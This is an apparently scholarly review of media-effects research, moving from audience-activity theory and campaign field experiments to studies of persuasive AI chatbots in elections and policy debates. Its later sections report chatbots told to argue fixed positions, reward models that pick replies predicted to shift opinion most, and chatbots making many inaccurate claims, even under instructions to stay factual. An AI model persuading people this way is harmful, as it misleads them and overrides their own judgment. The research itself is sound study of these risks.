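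In 1997 Jungkee Kim and Alan Rubin proposed a way to sort audience activities by their likely effect. They expected selecting a programme, paying attention to it and becoming involved in it to strengthen media effects, and avoidance, distraction and scepticism to weaken them. The outcomes they tried to predict included satisfaction and "parasocial interaction", the feeling of having a relationship with someone on screen. Neither is a change of opinion, so their scheme is more useful for classifying activity than for estimating persuasion.

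One person may also engage in activities from both of Kim and Rubin's groups. A Conservative who watches a Labour speech to find fault with it pays close attention but believes little of it. Researchers who measured only attention would class this viewer as easy to influence, while those who measured only scepticism would class the same viewer as hard to influence.

Surveys taken at one time also cannot show whether paying attention to a program leads to its effects or results from them. In *Audience Activity and Soap Opera Involvement*, Rubin and Perse (1987) studied 328 viewers of daytime soap operas and found that the viewers' motives, attitudes, activities and involvement were all correlated with one another. Paying attention may draw a viewer into a story, but a viewer may also pay attention because the story has already affected them.

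### Objections and replies

The most obvious weakness of the tradition is that it relies on what people say about their own motives. In the Israeli survey, only 16% called it very important to escape from everyday reality, but the researchers noted a somewhat puritanical attitude to self-indulgence in the country, so the low figure may partly reflect what people were willing to admit. Defenders can reply that people need only recognise a motive when they hear it, which is easier than explaining it unprompted, but people can still choose a respectable motive over the real one.

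Critics also consider the explanations circular. If a researcher infers from someone's television viewing that they need diversion, and then explains the viewing by that need, the explanation adds nothing. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the need separately from the use. Philip Palmgreen and colleagues did something close to this in 1980, when they asked viewers of television news what they sought from it and what they obtained. The two were moderately or strongly correlated, but people did not always get what they sought.

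A better test is to predict what people will give up when a new medium arrives. Klapper cites a comparison by Wilbur Schramm, Jack Lyle and Edwin Parker of children in two similar Canadian towns, only one of which had television. Children with television read fewer comics and pulp magazines and went to fewer films, but their more serious reading was much the same. One would expect this if television met the needs that comics had met. The results could have shown otherwise, so the explanation is not circular.

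Another objection is that people often use media without much purpose. McQuail, who had helped build the tradition, later wrote that a good deal of media use depends on circumstances and is only weakly motivated. Rubin distinguished instrumental use, in which people seek particular content for a purpose, from habitual or "ritualized" use, in which they turn to a medium to pass the time. One person may use the same medium in both ways, such as by turning on the radio for an election result one evening and for background noise the next.

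Researchers answered by treating activity as a matter of degree. Mark Levy and Sven Windahl argued in 1984 that people may also be active to different extents before, during and after exposure. A viewer may choose a programme carefully and then half-watch it, or come across one by accident and argue about it for a week. This reply is convincing, but if activity varies, researchers can no longer predict resistance from the general claim that the audience is active. They first have to measure how active people are, and in what way.

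It is also unclear whether habitual or instrumental users are easier to persuade. Kim and Rubin expected stronger effects among instrumental users, presumably because people with a purpose pay more attention. But habitual users may be less on guard and may encounter the same message many more times.

The objection with the widest implications is that people can choose only from what others decide to offer them. Arnheim examined 43 radio serials and found no factory worker, miner or labourer in an important role, so listeners could not find one by switching between these serials. Studies of why listeners preferred one serial to another would miss this omission.

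Critics have made this point since the research began. Livingstone recounts that the philosopher Theodor Adorno, who worked on Lazarsfeld's radio project, complained that its funding terms excluded any analysis of "the system itself". *The Uses of Mass Communications*, which Blumler and Katz edited in 1974 to launch their programme, included Philip Elliott's critique and his sociological alternative.

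Algorithms have strengthened the criticism. In *The Necessary Evolution of Mass Communication Research in a Fragmenting Media Landscape* (Boukes, Metzger and colleagues, 2026), Miriam Metzger argues that selective exposure is giving way to "selected exposure", in which software chooses what people see. She cites a 2024 experiment with fake TikTok and YouTube accounts registered to teenage boys. Some were used to search for neutral terms such as "gym tips" and others for misogynistic material. Every account received toxic content within 23 minutes, whatever the search terms. The experiment shows what the platforms supply, but not whether a real boy would have kept watching or what he would have believed.

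Supporters of the tradition can reply that audiences also influence supply, as Bauer argued, and that people still accept or ignore what an algorithm offers. Both claims are true, but the difficulty remains. The makers of radio serials studied their listeners to sell them soap. With a chatbot, control is split within a single exchange, because the user decides what to ask while the developer has a large say in how the system answers, including what the answer leaves out, which the user doesn't control by starting the conversation.

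### Two predictions for a medium that people consult by choice

Uses and gratifications research holds that people choose among competing media to meet their needs. If so, they should rarely start a conversation that offers only someone else's argument, but should readily start one that promises something they want, such as information, advice or company. They should also drop the chatbot if a friend or a newspaper meets the same need better. A researcher could test the first prediction by offering the same chatbot to two randomly chosen groups, describing it to one as a campaign's advocate and to the other as help with a question of their own. The prediction would fail if the same share of each group started a conversation.

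The other prediction is that, among people who are exposed, the effect depends on why they came and how they take part. People who want an answer and attend to it should change their views more than those who are passing the time, and scepticism should reduce the effect in either case. To test this, a researcher would record participants' motives before the conversation and then randomly assign participants to slanted or balanced answers. Comparing the two groups among people with the same motive would show how much the slant changed their views. If the slant had the same effect whatever the motive, motives might still explain who uses a chatbot but would not help to predict whom it persuades.

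## Experiments on political advertising and on viewers who choose their channel

The Erie County team had no comparison group of voters whom the campaign had missed, so it could not measure how much the campaign persuaded anyone. In field experiments, a campaign lists the voters it wants to persuade, and researchers randomly choose some of them to receive its letters, calls or visits. The researchers later use a survey or vote count to compare these voters with the rest. Most of these experiments find very small effects. Other experiments let people choose what to watch or read, and provide evidence on whether the effects are small because people are hard to persuade or because they are hard to reach.

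### Campaign contact before an election

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier studies, most of them randomised, with nine of their own. Campaigns that contacted voters in the last two months before a general election raised support for their candidate by 0.13 percentage points on average (margin of error −0.29 to 0.55). That is about one vote for every 800 people contacted, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading of the evidence.

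A small effect of political mail could mean only that few people read it. Kalla and Broockman dealt with this problem by working with Working America, a canvassing organisation. It first enrolled voters in online surveys on many subjects, which made them less likely to connect the questions with a later visit. Canvassers then visited these voters and began each conversation in the same way. They gave either a political pitch or a placebo message only after the right person had answered the door. The researchers compared only people who had come to the door. In the pitch, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter before making the case for a candidate.

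In the experiments that measured opinion during the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the pooled effect on which candidate voters preferred was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. This result fits poorly with Lazarsfeld's suggestion that talk succeeds where print and radio fail, because these voters had a face-to-face conversation with someone who had asked about their concerns.

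Poor canvassing does not explain the result, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary by about 11 points. In the earlier studies of ballot measures, where voters decide a policy question and the options carry no party label, contact moved votes by 3.2 points on average (margin of error 1.4 to 5.0). The average for primaries was 4.5 points, but its margin of error (−1.4 to 10.4) includes zero, so the evidence for primaries is weaker than Kalla and Broockman's summary suggests.

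Their explanation is that voters in a general election can rely on the candidates' party labels, and that by autumn they have already heard most of what a canvasser could tell them. The timing of the effects supports this. In August 2016, Working America's visits raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by about six points. The gain among those voters had disappeared by election day, and similar visits later in the autumn had no detectable effect even at first. Television advertisements for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, showed the same pattern. They raised his support by about five points when they ran months before the election, but the effect faded within a week, and the same advertising had no measurable effect closer to the vote.

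Kalla and Broockman reject the idea that persuasion by opposing campaigns cancelled out in their experiments, because an opposing campaign does not know who is in the treatment group and so cannot reply only to them. But competition could still matter less directly. Both groups had been hearing from both sides for months, which may be why one more message made no difference.

Kalla and Broockman found three exceptions close to an election, and warn that all of them could be flukes:

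- In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its view, then wrote to tell them that the Republican senator did not consistently do so. The letters moved votes by about four points.
- In North Carolina in 2016, flyers attacked the Republican governor for supporting a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters moved towards the Democrat and white voters moved away, so the canvassers dropped many white voters from their list.
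- In the 2016 presidential race in Ohio, Working America used an early experiment to find the voters most likely to respond, and gained nearly three points among those it then visited.

In each case, a campaign had an unusual opponent and paid heavily to find the few people who would respond to its message.

The canvassing result does not apply directly to chatbot experiments that ask about policies. A voter's choice between a Democrat and a Republican in October is probably much harder to influence than their opinion on a policy with no party label, as the results for ballot measures suggest.

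### One more advertisement, or none at all

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020) reports 59 experiments that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran in 2016 with 34,000 people and 49 political advertisements. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they randomly assigned a new sample of Americans to watch current presidential advertisements or one for car insurance. On average, a political advertisement moved opinion of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

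A small average effect could result from large effects in opposite directions that cancel out. If viewers mainly defend their existing opinions, an advertisement should persuade its own party's supporters and fail or backfire with the other party's. Coppock and colleagues found only partial support for this. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans responded about equally, and weakly, to both. Effects differed little between attack and promotional advertisements, or between contested and other states. The true effects on voting intention had an estimated standard deviation of two points, so even the best advertisements probably shifted voting intention by only a few points.

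*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses a larger collection of experiments, covering all 146 that American campaigns ran on one commercial testing platform in 2018 and 2020, with 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Because the archive is complete, campaigns could not leave out advertisements that failed. The average advertisement moved voting intention by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race, and in contests below the presidency by 1.2 points in 2020 and 2.3 points in 2018. Larger effects in the lower contests would be expected if people are easier to persuade about candidates they know less well, but the difference between the two years must have some other cause.

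These figures come from people who had just watched an advertisement in a survey, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in real campaigns. The campaigns studied were also all Democratic or left-leaning. The advertisements varied enough in their effects for a campaign to gain from testing them, but common theories about tone, emotion or the choice of speaker did not reliably predict which would work.

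All these experiments add a single advertisement to whatever people have already seen, so they could miss an effect that builds up over many advertisements. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that removed advertisements instead. For the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers with other advertisements. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users whose feeds Meta did not change saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week.

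Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. For opinions of Donald Trump, Allcott and colleagues can rule out a change of more than about a fortieth of a standard deviation. The advertisements could still give campaigns a reasonable return, since they are cheap. In a smaller field experiment that compared voting precincts, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found that digital advertisements had little effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

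However, the parties had not aimed most of the Facebook advertisements at people they might convert. Democrats mainly saw Democratic advertisements and Republicans mainly saw Republican ones, while undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than decided voters. About 46% of the presidential advertisements that people saw asked for donations, and only 26% tried to persuade. Because few people saw the other side's case, the experiment is poor evidence of how they respond to it, though it is good evidence of what campaigns achieved on these platforms.

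### Giving viewers a way out

Television viewers do much of this sorting themselves. In experiments published in 2012 and 2013, the political scientists Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson randomly assigned half of their participants to a liberal, conservative or entertainment programme, and let the other half choose among the same three. Partisan programmes had weaker average effects when people could switch to entertainment.

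When people can choose what to watch, a partisan programme's average effect shrinks partly because fewer of them see it. Suppose the programme moves everyone who watches it by six points. If half of the people who can choose watch a cookery show instead, the average effect for that group falls to three points, although nobody has become harder to persuade.

The average could also fall because people who stay with the news respond less than people who leave. Arceneaux and Johnson's comparison could not separate the two explanations. *Persuading the enemy* (De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues, 2019) explains that the comparison lacked a common measure of preferences in both halves, so it had to treat everyone with a free choice as a single group. Gaines and Kuklinski's method of subtracting averages doesn't solve this, because it works with only two options. With three, someone who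 turns down Fox News might pick either MSNBC or the cookery show.

### Asking for preferences first

De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues solved the problem by asking everyone for their preference before assigning anything. Their experiment had 7,298 American participants and five steps:

1. Participants said which of three sources they would choose to read: Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network.
2. They answered unrelated questions and did other tasks, so that their first answer would have less influence on what they did later.
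3. The researchers randomly put half of them in an assigned group and half in a free-choice group.
4. In the assigned group, each person received one of the three articles at random. In the free-choice group, people picked one. The Fox article opposed legalising marijuana, the MSNBC article supported it and the Food Network article was about grocery shopping.
5. Everyone answered the same ten questions about marijuana and drug policy.

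The analysis compares people who stated the same preference but received different articles. Because the articles were assigned at random, the difference between these people's average opinions estimates the articles' effect on people with that preference. In this invented example, people in the assigned group rate their opposition to legalisation from 0 to 100.

| Stated preference | Average after Fox article | Average after MSNBC article | Effect of reading Fox instead of MSNBC |
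|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 52 | 49 | 3 points |
| Food Network | 40 | 34 | 6 points |
| MSNBC | 34 | 32 | 2 points |

Suppose that in the free-choice group, people who pick Fox average 52 and people who pick MSNBC average 32. If both audiences had read the MSNBC article, their averages would have been 49 and 32. So 17 of the 20 points between them reflect differences between the people who choose each channel, and only three come from reading different articles. An ordinary survey would find the same 20-point gap, which a reader might attribute entirely to the channels. The table also shows a six-point effect on people who would have avoided both political articles, which a survey of the channels' audiences could not measure.

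In the real experiment, people who chose Fox and people who chose MSNBC differed by 16 points when converted to a 100-point scale. Reading Fox instead of MSNBC made people who preferred entertainment four points more opposed to legalisation. The effect was 3.5 points among people who preferred Fox and 1.8 points among those who preferred MSNBC, the last too small to distinguish from zero. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues emphasise the effect on people who preferred entertainment, but it was hardly larger than the effect on people who preferred Fox. People who avoided political news were not clearly harder to persuade than people who chose it.

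The researchers also estimated that the gap would shrink by about a third if the two partisan audiences swapped articles. That figure depends on comparing two slanted articles with each other. A Fox reader who receives the MSNBC article encounters one argument and misses another, so the 3.5 points do not show how much the MSNBC article alone persuaded anyone.

These estimates are also fragile, because people do not always choose what they say they prefer. In the free-choice group, between 81% and 84% picked the source they had named. If the average responses of people who say they prefer entertainment differed by two points from those of people who would really choose it, the direction of the four-point effect would be uncertain. After allowing for sampling error, a one-point difference would be enough. The researchers found broadly similar patterns with three other news topics, which gives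 the estimates some support, but those replications also measured opinion after a single article.

Offering people only three sources also exaggerates the demand for political news. When the researchers offered several kinds of entertainment in a pretest, so many people chose entertainment that the full experiment would have needed a larger sample than they could afford. In ordinary life, people have almost endless alternatives, so many of those whom a partisan article might influence will never open it.

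### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

*Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025) reports a field experiment that changed what committed viewers watched for a month, whereas showing people a single article cannot reveal what a lasting change of channel would do. According to CJR (2022), the researchers recruited regular Fox News viewers who watched CNN for less than 30 minutes a month. Of these viewers, 92% called themselves Republicans. Fortune (2022) reports a sample of 763 people, who typically watched about 14 hours of Fox a week.

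In September 2020, during the presidential campaign, Broockman and Kalla offered a randomly chosen group of more than 300 viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead of Fox, and regularly quizzed them on what CNN had broadcast. The group watched an average of nearly six hours of CNN a week.

According to the researchers' own account in EGAP's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, the change affected viewers' factual beliefs, attitudes, overall political views and which issues they considered important. Broockman and Kalla attribute much of this to "partisan coverage filtering", in which a network reports the facts that help its side and leaves out those that don't. A Fox viewer who switched to CNN therefore encountered new information as well as a different opinion about familiar events. As with agenda-setting, viewers have no argument to reject when a network leaves something out.

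Broockman told The College Fix, a student news site, that when the payments stopped, viewers went back to Fox and their political beliefs returned to what they had been. The return to Fox suggests that a month of CNN had not given them a taste for it. Their beliefs may have changed back because CNN's influence simply faded, as Working America's did in Ohio, or because Fox persuaded them again. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because viewers stopped watching CNN and resumed watching Fox at about the same time.

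The payments and quizzes also make the experiment a poor guide to casual viewing. People who expect questions about a broadcast probably pay closer attention than people who have it on during dinner. Participants replaced one channel with another, so the result, as in the marijuana experiment, measures the difference between two sets of programmes rather than the effect of adding CNN to what they already watched.

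### Why small effects need not mean resistant minds

Before the experiment, Fox viewers could have switched to CNN on any evening but seldom did. When they were paid to watch it, many of their opinions changed. A researcher who had only observed them beforehand would have seen a loyal audience with stable opinions and might have concluded that they were hard to persuade. In terms of the accounting formula, CNN had very little reach among these viewers, but its effect given exposure was well above zero.

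People may also avoid a source for reasons that have little to do with its content. In *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, Peterson and Kagalwala use web browsing records to show that Americans are hostile to news sources associated with the other party, although they rarely encounter them. They argue that this hostility relies on inaccurate stereotypes, and that exposure can improve people's opinion of such sources. *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy* (Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer test of exposure, a seven-month field experiment in Türkiye. The researchers assigned participants online outlets from across the political divide. Participants consumed more of these outlets, and there was some evidence that their political views became more moderate.

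*Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, another 2025 article by Broockman and Kalla, argues that the non-political attractions of partisan channels can get people into the habit of watching them without fully sharing their slant. A source can thus reach people who would have avoided it if it had offered only politics.

But avoidance cannot explain every small effect. The voters Working America canvassed had opened the door and listened, but their votes did not change. Either they had already heard the arguments from both sides or they rejected them out of party loyalty, and the experiments cannot fully separate these explanations. The Ohio visits support the first, because the canvassers persuaded people in August, and those people presumably had much the same party loyalties in November. But campaigns also remind people which side they are on, so loyalty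 may have had more influence by election day.

Low conversion rates in ordinary life are therefore weak evidence that people would resist a message if they received it without strong competition. People would avoid a medium they already use for other reasons less than Fox viewers avoided CNN. Its messages would still compete with everything else they hear, and such competition may have erased Working America's gains in Ohio.

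## Experiments that assign people to talk with a persuasive chatbot

Broockman and Kalla had to pay Fox viewers to watch CNN to learn how it would affect their opinions. Most experiments on persuasive chatbots likewise pay people to take part and assign them a conversation. These experiments therefore measure the effect of a conversation on people who have one, which ranges from two or three points for American presidential candidates to more than fifteen for some policies.

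### What a conversation adds to a message

The largest study, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025, included 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model to argue for a fixed position, whatever the participant thought, and assigned it one of eight strategies at random. A control group had no persuasive conversation. On average across all the variations tested, a conversation moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

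Some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of talking with it. A message by GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, moved readers 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more. For the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved readers 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. Reading a short message thus had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The remaining third may not come from the back-and-forth, because nine minutes of conversation usually contain far more material than 200 words.

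In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear gain from interaction when they tried to persuade Americans on controversial issues. The two results are compatible, since a smaller study could easily miss a three-point gain.

Chatbots have become more persuasive relative to real campaign material as the models have improved. In an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and 12,988 Americans. A video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average.

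The chatbots also had a larger effect than the video when they argued against a $15 minimum wage, at 13.6 points compared with 5.9. But a technical fault had replaced the minimum-wage video with a blank page, so the researchers took the video's effect from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two samples, which reduced it from 9.7 points to 5.9. The tuition result is more reliable, although people spent at most a minute on that video, while the median conversation ran to seven turns.

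The video's result may be the more surprising one, because it moved opinion on tuition by more than 13 points, while advertisements for presidential candidates typically move voting intention by less than one. Much of the gap in results between chatbot and campaign experiments therefore probably comes from the questions researchers ask, since opinions about a policy people seldom think about are easier to change than their choice of president.

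### Voters who already have a candidate

In an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

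Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the conversations moved candidate preference by two or three points on a 100-point scale. People who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved more than those who already supported that candidate. According to the referee reports published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), about 34% of the effect remained after 41 days, during or after a campaign in which these voters also heard from both real candidates.

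The experiment also measured how people said they would vote. The share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who had talked with the pro-Trump one, and the share choosing Trump was 2.2 points higher in the pro-Trump group. Like the comparison of Fox and MSNBC articles, these figures show the difference between the effects of two opposing messages, so either conversation alone probably had a smaller effect.

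Some of this change came from strengthening existing supporters rather than converting opponents. The researchers had told the chatbot to encourage its own candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage the other candidate's supporters. Trump supporters rated themselves 2.2 points more likely to vote after the pro-Trump conversation than after the pro-Harris one, and the corresponding figure for Harris supporters was 2.1 points. Neither chatbot detectably lowered turnout intentions among its opponents. The strengthening of existing supporters resembles what the Erie County team found, but the movement among opponents that came with it does not.

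Effects were larger elsewhere:

| Contest | Difference in the share choosing the candidate after opposing conversations |
|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris 3.1 points, Trump 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney 8.4 points, Pierre Poilievre 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski 9.5 points, Karol Nawrocki 6.3 points |

In Massachusetts, 501 people talked with a chatbot about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and support for it shifted by 10 to 23 points, depending on the group. These shifts were larger than those in the presidential race, which resembles Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaigns persuade people more easily on ballot measures than in general elections.

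Party labels cannot be the whole explanation, because Canadian and Polish voters had them too. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. If so, a chatbot would be least persuasive in the contests with the highest campaign spending.

### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

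Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and the computing power used in this stage is a common measure of its scale. In post-training, developers adapt the model to a purpose, such as holding a conversation.

The 2025 study separated the effects of scale and post-training by giving a set of freely available models identical post-training. A tenfold increase in scale made these models 1.8 points more persuasive. Scale had no reliable effect among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a hundredfold increase in scale would add only 3.2 points.

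They also trained models specifically to persuade. In one method, the models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This brought no detectable gain. The other method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most.

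Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the freely available models' average of 7.3, but only 0.6 to the commercial models' average of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues report in their preprint that it lifted one small model from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone who can collect enough conversations could do the same without access to the largest models.

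Here the exchange that Bauer described works against the audience. Radio producers learned what listeners liked, but a reward model is trained on measured changes of opinion, so it rewards persuasion rather than the audience's satisfaction.

Personalisation made surprisingly little difference, given the public concern about it. The researchers tried telling the model the participant's starting opinion and the reasons the participant had written for it, training models on conversations labelled with nine further facts such as age, gender and party, and giving the same information to a reward model. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (margin of error 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones. When Lin's team told a chatbot in Poland to avoid personalising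 its arguments, it persuaded people about as well as it did without that instruction.

These results concern extra data about a person, but a chatbot without such data can still answer the objection someone has just typed. In the American election experiment, replies that responded to a participant's own arguments were associated with larger changes in preference. That correlation may reflect the participants as much as the replies, since people who explain their reasons give the chatbot more to respond to and may also be more open to discussion.

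Personalising a message makes it more persuasive only if different people are persuaded by different arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people differ less in this respect than many theories assume. This is some evidence against the idea that audiences interpret messages so differently that no single message can persuade most of them. It isn't decisive, because two people can interpret an argument differently and still change their ratings by the same amount. Age and party may also be poor predictors of how someone will interpret an argument.

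### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

A nine-point effect is easier to interpret when compared with what a skilled person can achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues made that comparison in their 2026 experiments, which used text conversations about ten UK policies. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

| Persuader | Preparation | Average effect compared with a neutral chat |
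|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
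| AI | Instructions to supply information | About 13 points |

The tournament began with 1,154 people, so its top performers were roughly the best tenth. Most of the human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the best canvassers, debaters and tournament performers could win up to £1,000. None of the individuals measured in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

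The coaching tool let debaters talk with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but they did not become detectably more persuasive.

The AI normally sent 294 words per message in under a second, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to a debater's speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, margin of error −1.7 to 1.6). On this evidence, the AI won because it could write so much so quickly, not because it argued better, sentence for sentence, than a well-prepared human.

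The format also favoured the AI. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and the canvassers were presumably more used to talking than typing. The human persuaders were all strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, so the comparison leaves out trust in a familiar person, which the Erie County team had thought was one of conversation's main advantages.

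The last experiment gave the canvassers a better chance, because they asked for donations to Save the Children, a charity for which their firm had raised more than £800,000. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI raised it by 21p. Most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts rather than more givers. The experiment shows an effect on what people did, not only on their survey answers, although the sums were tiny and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

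### Whether the supply of information explains the effect

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive because it makes many relevant, checkable claims in a conversation, and several kinds of evidence support this.

In the 2025 study, instructing the chatbot to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from psychology were less effective than simply telling it to persuade: moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out personal experience without judging it. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the conditions the researchers tested.

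The results of slowing the AI down also support the account. Slowing it down cut the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points on 100-point scales, while their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by little more than half as much. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference between human and AI persuaders.

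But the researchers never varied the number of claims alone. Slowing the AI also shortened its messages and made people wait a minute and a half for each reply. These changes might weaken an argument for other reasons. The wait, for example, could give people time to think of objections.

The coached debaters made about 54% more claims than before, with no detectable gain in persuasion. But the increase was only 1.6 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would add half a point, too little for the experiment to detect. It is harder to explain why the slowed AI was only as persuasive as the coached debaters when it made about 12 claims and they, by these figures, made fewer than five. Either the debaters' claims were better chosen or something besides the number of claims affected persuasion.

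The strongest evidence against a simple rule comes from the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues. In its first experiment they used the same information prompt as the 2025 study and found no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. A second experiment, with 6,157 people and models released later, gave the same answer, but the average concealed large differences:

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use information |
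|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 points | 20.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 points | 13.6 points |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 points | 13.7 points |

The figures are changes in the percentage of people who agreed with the chatbot's side. Most differences are small compared with their margins of error, but GPT-5's effect fell by nearly half when it was instructed to rely on information.

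Chen and colleagues also used an AI model to rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Explicit sources and numbers had no association with changes of opinion. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to sign a petition, had the strongest positive association, and rebutting the participant had the strongest negative one. Participants' responses may partly explain these patterns, because a chatbot has more reason to suggest a petition to someone who is starting to agree and to rebut someone who keeps objecting. Transcripts alone therefore cannot show which strategies work.

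Removing facts gave mixed results. In Canada and Poland, Lin's team told some chatbots to persuade without facts or evidence. In Canada, the share of people choosing Poilievre rose by 2.5 points during these conversations, compared with 7.2 points when the chatbot could use facts. The restriction did not significantly reduce the effect on votes for Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. It did reduce persuasion in both countries when the measure was candidate preference rather than vote. But the instruction also banned reasoning and critical thinking, and one referee, in the reports on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, called it "extremely lobotomizing". A chatbot that isn't allowed to reason is likely to persuade badly whether or not facts are what normally persuades people.

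There is good evidence that AI is more persuasive than people who have to type mostly because it can produce relevant material quickly. The evidence that telling a chatbot to cite more facts will make it more persuasive is much weaker. A recent model may supply plenty of claims without that instruction, and following the instruction too closely could leave less room for other things that persuade, such as an appeal to fairness.

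### The cost in accuracy

A chatbot that persuades by making many claims may run out of accurate ones. In the 2025 study, an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals judged 81% of the chatbots' claims accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move people 15.9 points on average, with about 30% of the claims inaccurate.

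False claims did not seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. David Rand, who co-wrote both 2025 studies, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, though, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

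In the election experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, in all three countries and across models. Vargiu and Nai note that this happened even though the chatbots had instructions to stay factual. A chatbot used by a campaign or a voter could therefore mislead even if no one asked it to.

### What paid participants can show about active audiences

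Participants in the two UK studies had chosen to join a survey, but they did not choose the issue they discussed or the side they heard. They could leave the conversation after two turns, but most stayed for several more. In the 2026 study, they stayed for about 6.4 turns with the slowed AI, even though they waited a minute and a half for each message, and for only 4.7 turns with the coached debaters.

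This persistence suggests that people found the conversations interesting, but they may also have felt obliged to finish a paid task properly, or feared that leaving early would count against them. The 2025 study also excluded people who failed a short writing test beforehand, as Hackenburg and colleagues explain, so it left out some of those least likely to enjoy a typed discussion.

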